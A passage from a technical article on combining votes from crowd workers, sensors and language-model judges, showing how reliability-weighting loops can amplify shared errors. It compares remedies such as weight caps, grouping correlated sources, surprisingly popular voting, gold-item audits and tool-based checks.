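| The three weaker judges | Equal votes | Votes weighted by agreement | One of the better judges alone |
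|---|---|---|---|
| Make independent mistakes | 78% | 81% | 75% |
| Always pick the longer answer, which is better 60% of the time | 60% | 60% | 75% |

The first row assumes enough comparisons for the log-odds weights to match the judges' true reliabilities. In the second row, the three weaker judges always form the majority, so they agree with the panel on 100% of comparisons. The two better judges agree with it on only 55% and get almost no weight.

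Scoring judges by their own consistency wouldn't solve this. A judge that always picks the longer answer never contradicts itself, because lengths can't form a cycle. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent majority with a shared bias could pass that bias on to BT-σ's ranking, and that a consistent minority can gain weight even if it disagrees with the others. But the formula limits the minority's gain because it fits all the judges to one ranking. If the others determine that ranking, a consistent judge with an unrelated ranking looks as noisy as one that guesses.

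Weighting therefore helps most when some judges are much noisier than others. The panel in the BT-σ test included one such judge, Llama-3.2-3B, whose ranking of the summaries correlated at only 0.16 with the human ratings. Kohli's nine judges were more alike, with error rates between 28% and 36% on MNLI, and they often failed on the same items, so weighting could remove little noise. This is why even human labels improved the vote by only 0.2 points.

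## What stops the loop from amplifying errors?

Some remedies change how the system scores a source. Others limit how much weight a score can give a source, start the loop from a better starting point, or bring in evidence from outside the votes. The failing run with X, Y, A, B and C is a small test that can be applied to all of them. In that run, a majority vote got seven of ten items right, and the loop then got six.

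| Remedy | Result on the ten items |
|---|---|
| None | 6 right |
| Score each source against the others only | 6 right |
| Cap estimated reliability at 0.9 | 6 right |
| Start from the three-source formula | All 10 tied |
| Count X and Y as one vote, then run the loop | 6 right |
| Accept an answer only if X and Y agree with most of A, B and C | 6 right, 4 left open |
| Check the four closest votes against the truth | 10 right |

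Ten items can show that a remedy leaves shared errors in place, but not how often it helps on other data.

### Scoring each source against the others only

A source's own vote helps to choose the answer it is scored against, so five people who answer by tossing coins can each expect an agreement score of 0.69. If the system leaves out a source's own answer when it scores that source, a coin-tosser's expected score falls to 0.5, which earns no weight. This change adds almost no computation.

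It still lets a source gain credit from a partner that makes the same mistakes. When the system scores X, Y still votes. The other four sources split two against two on items 1 to 3, and each tie counts as half a match. X misses item 4 and matches the remaining six, so it scores 7.5 out of 10, or 0.75. A scores only 0.5, partly because X, Y and one other source form a wrong majority on items 2 and 3, where A is right. X and Y therefore still decide every answer.

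Karger and colleagues built this correction into their algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues tested a version of that algorithm on five real datasets, it beat majority voting on one and did worse on four. On pairs of sentences, for example, its error rate was 39.8%, against 10.3% for majority voting. Dawid and Skene's method, which does count a source's own vote, beat majority voting on all five. A method's other assumptions can therefore matter more than whether it counts a source's own vote.

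### Limiting the weights

Gao and Zhou cap every estimated reliability, but their proof allows only a narrow range for the cap. With a million items and an average squared margin of 0.5, the cap has to be about 0.88.

X and Y score 0.9 after the first vote, so a cap at 0.9 leaves their weights unchanged and they dominate the next round. Only a cap below about 0.65 would keep item 4 correct, and the loop would then return the same seven right answers as the majority vote. Lowering the cap makes any weighted method behave more like a plain vote.

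Smoothing works better than a cap for sources with short records. Suppose the system adds four imaginary answers to every record, two right and two wrong. A website whose only answer matched the vote then has an estimated reliability of 3/5 and a weight of 0.41, whereas a cap at 0.99 would give it a weight of 4.60. Two sites that have each matched 900 of 1,000 answers keep weights of 2.18 each and easily outvote it.

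For sensors, Rezvani and colleagues add a small constant to the variance before taking its reciprocal. A constant of 0.001, applied to the final distances in their eight-sensor example, would reduce sensor 2's weight from 6.47 billion to 1,000 and sensor 1's from 322 to 244. In the collusion attack, the same constant would leave the estimate at 18.46 degrees, while the honest sensors average 19.90.

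### Better starts and fewer rounds

A better starting estimate helps when the initial vote is bad and the sources contain enough independent evidence to show it. Often the vote is good enough. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 workers who each answered about a fifth of 1,000 items. EM had an error rate of 7.64% when started from their spectral method and 7.65% when started from a majority vote, compared with 18.85% for majority voting alone. Colluding sensors are harder to handle. The pairwise starting estimate that Rezvani and colleagues designed made the loop more robust, but attackers could still shift the results considerably, so the method also needs a separate check to find and remove the attackers' sensors.

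For workers with a single reliability each, Zhang and colleagues start EM from the three-source formula. In the failing run, X and Y agree on all ten items, but each agrees with A, B and C exactly half the time. The formula gives every source a reliability of 0.5, so every item ends in a tie, and further rounds of EM never break the ties. A user would at least see that the data were inconclusive.

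Running the loop from several starting points can reveal that the result depends on the start, but the best-fitting result may still be wrong, as in the failing run.

Stopping early limits the damage from later rounds and sacrifices little accuracy when the starting point is good. Gao and Zhou's error bound holds after one round, and they say that more rounds may remove a few errors without improving the rate. Training a language model on frozen labels uses the same idea. In the failing run, however, the damage occurs in the first reweighting.

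### Grouping sources that share errors

If X and Y count as one vote, items 1 to 3 become ties and the other seven answers are right. Breaking the ties at random gives 8.5 right answers on average, better than the majority vote.

Running the loop after that removes the gain. With ties counted as half a match, the pair scores 0.75 and A, B and C score 0.65 each. On items 1 to 3, the pair and the one source that shares its mistake outvote the other two by 1.72 to 1.24. The pair's score rises to 0.9, item 4 changes to the wrong answer, and the run ends with the same six right answers as before. Leaving out each source's own vote as well doesn't help, because the pair still scores higher, at 0.6 to the others' 0.5.

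A more cautious rule requires agreement between groups that usually disagree, as Community Notes does. If an answer needs support from both the X–Y pair and most of A, B and C, the system accepts answers to items 5 to 10, all of them correct, and leaves open items 1 to 4, which are the ones that need checking. The rule fails when both groups share a false belief.

All of these rules require knowing which sources belong together. *CARE*, a method for panels of language models, estimates judges' biases and correlations without labels, according to *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026). Any such method still relies on assumptions about which sources depend on each other. Grouping also gives worse results when the largest group is the most accurate, as Berti-Equille found with 13 AI agents.

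### Asking people what others will answer

Another approach is to ask each person for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) uses example numbers to show how the method can overturn such a majority. Suppose 60% of people say yes and predict that 90% will say yes, while the 40% who say no predict that 60% will say yes. The average prediction is 78% yes. Only 60% say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted and wins.

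This works because people who know the less familiar fact often also know that others will miss it. The size of a majority is not enough to identify the right answer. A 60% vote for an answer is weak evidence if 80% would have chosen it had it been true (*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, 2017). Asking people how confident they are is not enough either, since Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with the same votes and confidence levels but opposite right answers.

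In tests on 490 items, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. Errors fell by 48% on questions about state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. On 81% of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted a vote split between 40% and 60%, which left the method few chances to overturn the majority.

Results for future events are weaker. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared the two methods on American football games, elections and basketball games:

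| Predictions | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| Football, all participants | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, best scorers on a knowledge quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Elections, best scorers on a knowledge quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Basketball, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

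The gains are small, at most 6.5 games out of 465 for basketball, and appear mainly among people who had shown they knew the subject.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapted the idea to panels of language models. They estimated the models' predictions from how often the models' answers occurred together, instead of asking for the predictions directly. With four simulated models that made independent errors on two-option questions, the surprisingly popular rule was right 79.9% of the time, majority voting 85.1%, and a reversed version of the surprisingly popular rule 90.5%.

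Their best label-free weights also raised accuracy on real questions, for example from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU. On MMLU questions where at least two of four models chose the same wrong option, accuracy rose only from 17.2% to 24.8%, so most shared mistakes remained.

The method also can't find an answer that nobody knows, and a dishonest voter can help an option win by predicting that few people will choose it. With many options, each person must predict every option's vote share. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) gives a case with three possible truths in which the most surprisingly popular answer is wrong.

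### Checking some answers against the truth

Gold items are questions whose true answers the operator already knows. A source's score on them does not depend on any vote, so neither its own vote nor a partner that shares its errors can raise that score. An audit provides the same check after the sources have answered, by finding the true answers to some of the items.

In the failing run, the four closest votes are on items 1 to 4, each decided by three to two. An audit of those items shows that X and Y each got none right, while A, B and C each got three right. If sources that got half or fewer right are given no weight, A, B and C decide the answers and all ten are correct.

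That result depends on giving X and Y zero weight rather than a negative weight. The audit covers exactly the items they got wrong, so their estimated reliability is 0, while their true reliability is 0.6. With log-odds weights and estimates limited to between 0.01 and 0.99, X and Y would each get a weight of −4.60. The system would then treat their right answers on items 5 to 10 as evidence for the opposite answers and get all six items wrong.

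A random sample avoids this bias but needs to be larger. Only 115 of the 210 possible samples of four items give X and Y a score of one half or less. An operator can also check close votes more often and weight the results to correct for it. If the audit covers all four close items and two random ones from the other six, and counts each of those two three times, X and Y score 0 on the close items and 6 on the rest. Their total of 6 out of 10 matches their true share.

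An audit should include some unanimous answers, because checking only close votes would miss mistakes that every source shares. Kohli's nine model judges sometimes all made the same mistake.

### How many gold items, and where to spend them

The number of random items needed to tell two sources apart depends on how much their reliabilities differ. If the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, about 9 items are enough for the gap between the sources' scores to be twice its standard error. If they are 0.6 and 0.7, it takes about 180. Both figures assume that the two sources err independently.

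Published advice falls within this range. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends between a few tens and a hundred gold items, whose answers are certain and whose format and mix match the other questions. An older rule from Liu, Steyvers and Ihler's *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* sets the number at the square root of the number of answers a worker gives, so 20 gold items for 400 answers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that this rule applies to estimation tasks, such as guessing prices. It also warns that workers notice gold questions that keep reappearing from a small pool. They can then take more care over those questions alone.

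Giving a statistical model the true labels for a few items can make it worse. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured how well a model ranked unlabelled items, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On data with weakly separated classes, the score was 0.650 without labels, 0.517 with 5% of the items labelled and 0.648 with half labelled. Six of the 15 fits with 5% labelled ranked the items in reverse order. The model fitted with labels no longer assumed that the judge is better than chance, and a few labels were not enough to make up for that.

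Which items people label can matter more than how many they label. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) studied programs that grade how relevant a passage is to a search topic. Sixteen human labels per topic raised agreement with official assessors by 0.096 to 0.166 on a scale where 1 is perfect. More than half of that gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. Labelling the three passages that a search engine ranked highest changed agreement by at most 0.031, which could be due to chance.

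When the sources are model judges, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* found that a limited set of labels is usually better used to learn how much to trust each judge than to keep only the most accurate ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises having humans label at least 30 randomly chosen items per condition and using none of them to tune the judge.

Human labels can also correct a judge's estimate of how many answers are right. If a judge marks 70% of answers as right, and a check against human labels shows that it accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the true share is (0.70 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 67%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares this correction with having people grade a sample of the answers directly. The corrected estimate is more precise only under some conditions, so it is worth comparing the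 two methods before collecting labels.

### Checking every answer with a tool

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks to improve TTRL, which trains a model on its own majority answers. A second model turns each solution into a short program and runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets five votes instead of one.

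Suppose 40 of 64 solutions give a wrong answer and 24 give the right one. If 10 of the right solutions and 3 of the wrong ones pass the check, and each solution that passes counts as five votes instead of one, the right answer wins 64 votes to 52.

The method beat plain TTRL in all 15 comparisons, across five models and three maths tests. One small maths model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. On logic puzzles, plain TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with checks raised it to 78.5%.

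The checker was right only about 73% of the time, so Liao and colleagues got better results from giving extra votes to solutions that passed than from discarding every solution that failed. With a very weak checker, the labels were less stable than with a plain majority vote. Letting the model use the tool while solving problems, and then voting as usual, lowered accuracy. The remedy also requires answers that can be checked mechanically, and most medical diagnoses can't be.

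### Warning signs without true answers

Some signs of trouble are visible in the answers alone, but each has another possible explanation:

- Different starting points lead to different answers. This shows that the data do not settle the question, but the same result from every start can still be wrong.
- One source or pair holds most of the weight. X and Y held 78% of it in round 2 of the failing run, but Q also became dominant in the successful run, where it was right on every item.
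- Pairs of sources agree in ways that independent errors can't explain. The test needs many items. With ten, the standard error of a net agreement is about 0.3, and the test can't say which pair shares errors.
- A sensor's errors don't follow a bell curve. Colluders can avoid this by adding noise.
- During training, agreement jumps while the variety of answers shrinks. Learning to solve the problems also raises agreement, so the more telling sign is the same answer to different questions.

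With a few true answers, an operator can test directly whether the loop is more accurate than the majority vote. The two can differ in accuracy only on items where their answers differ, so only those items need checking. In each five-source run, they differ on one item. The loop corrected the majority's answer to item 1 in the successful run, and replaced a correct answer to item 4 with a wrong one in the failing run. This check misses errors that both methods make, such as those on items 1 to 3 in the failing run.
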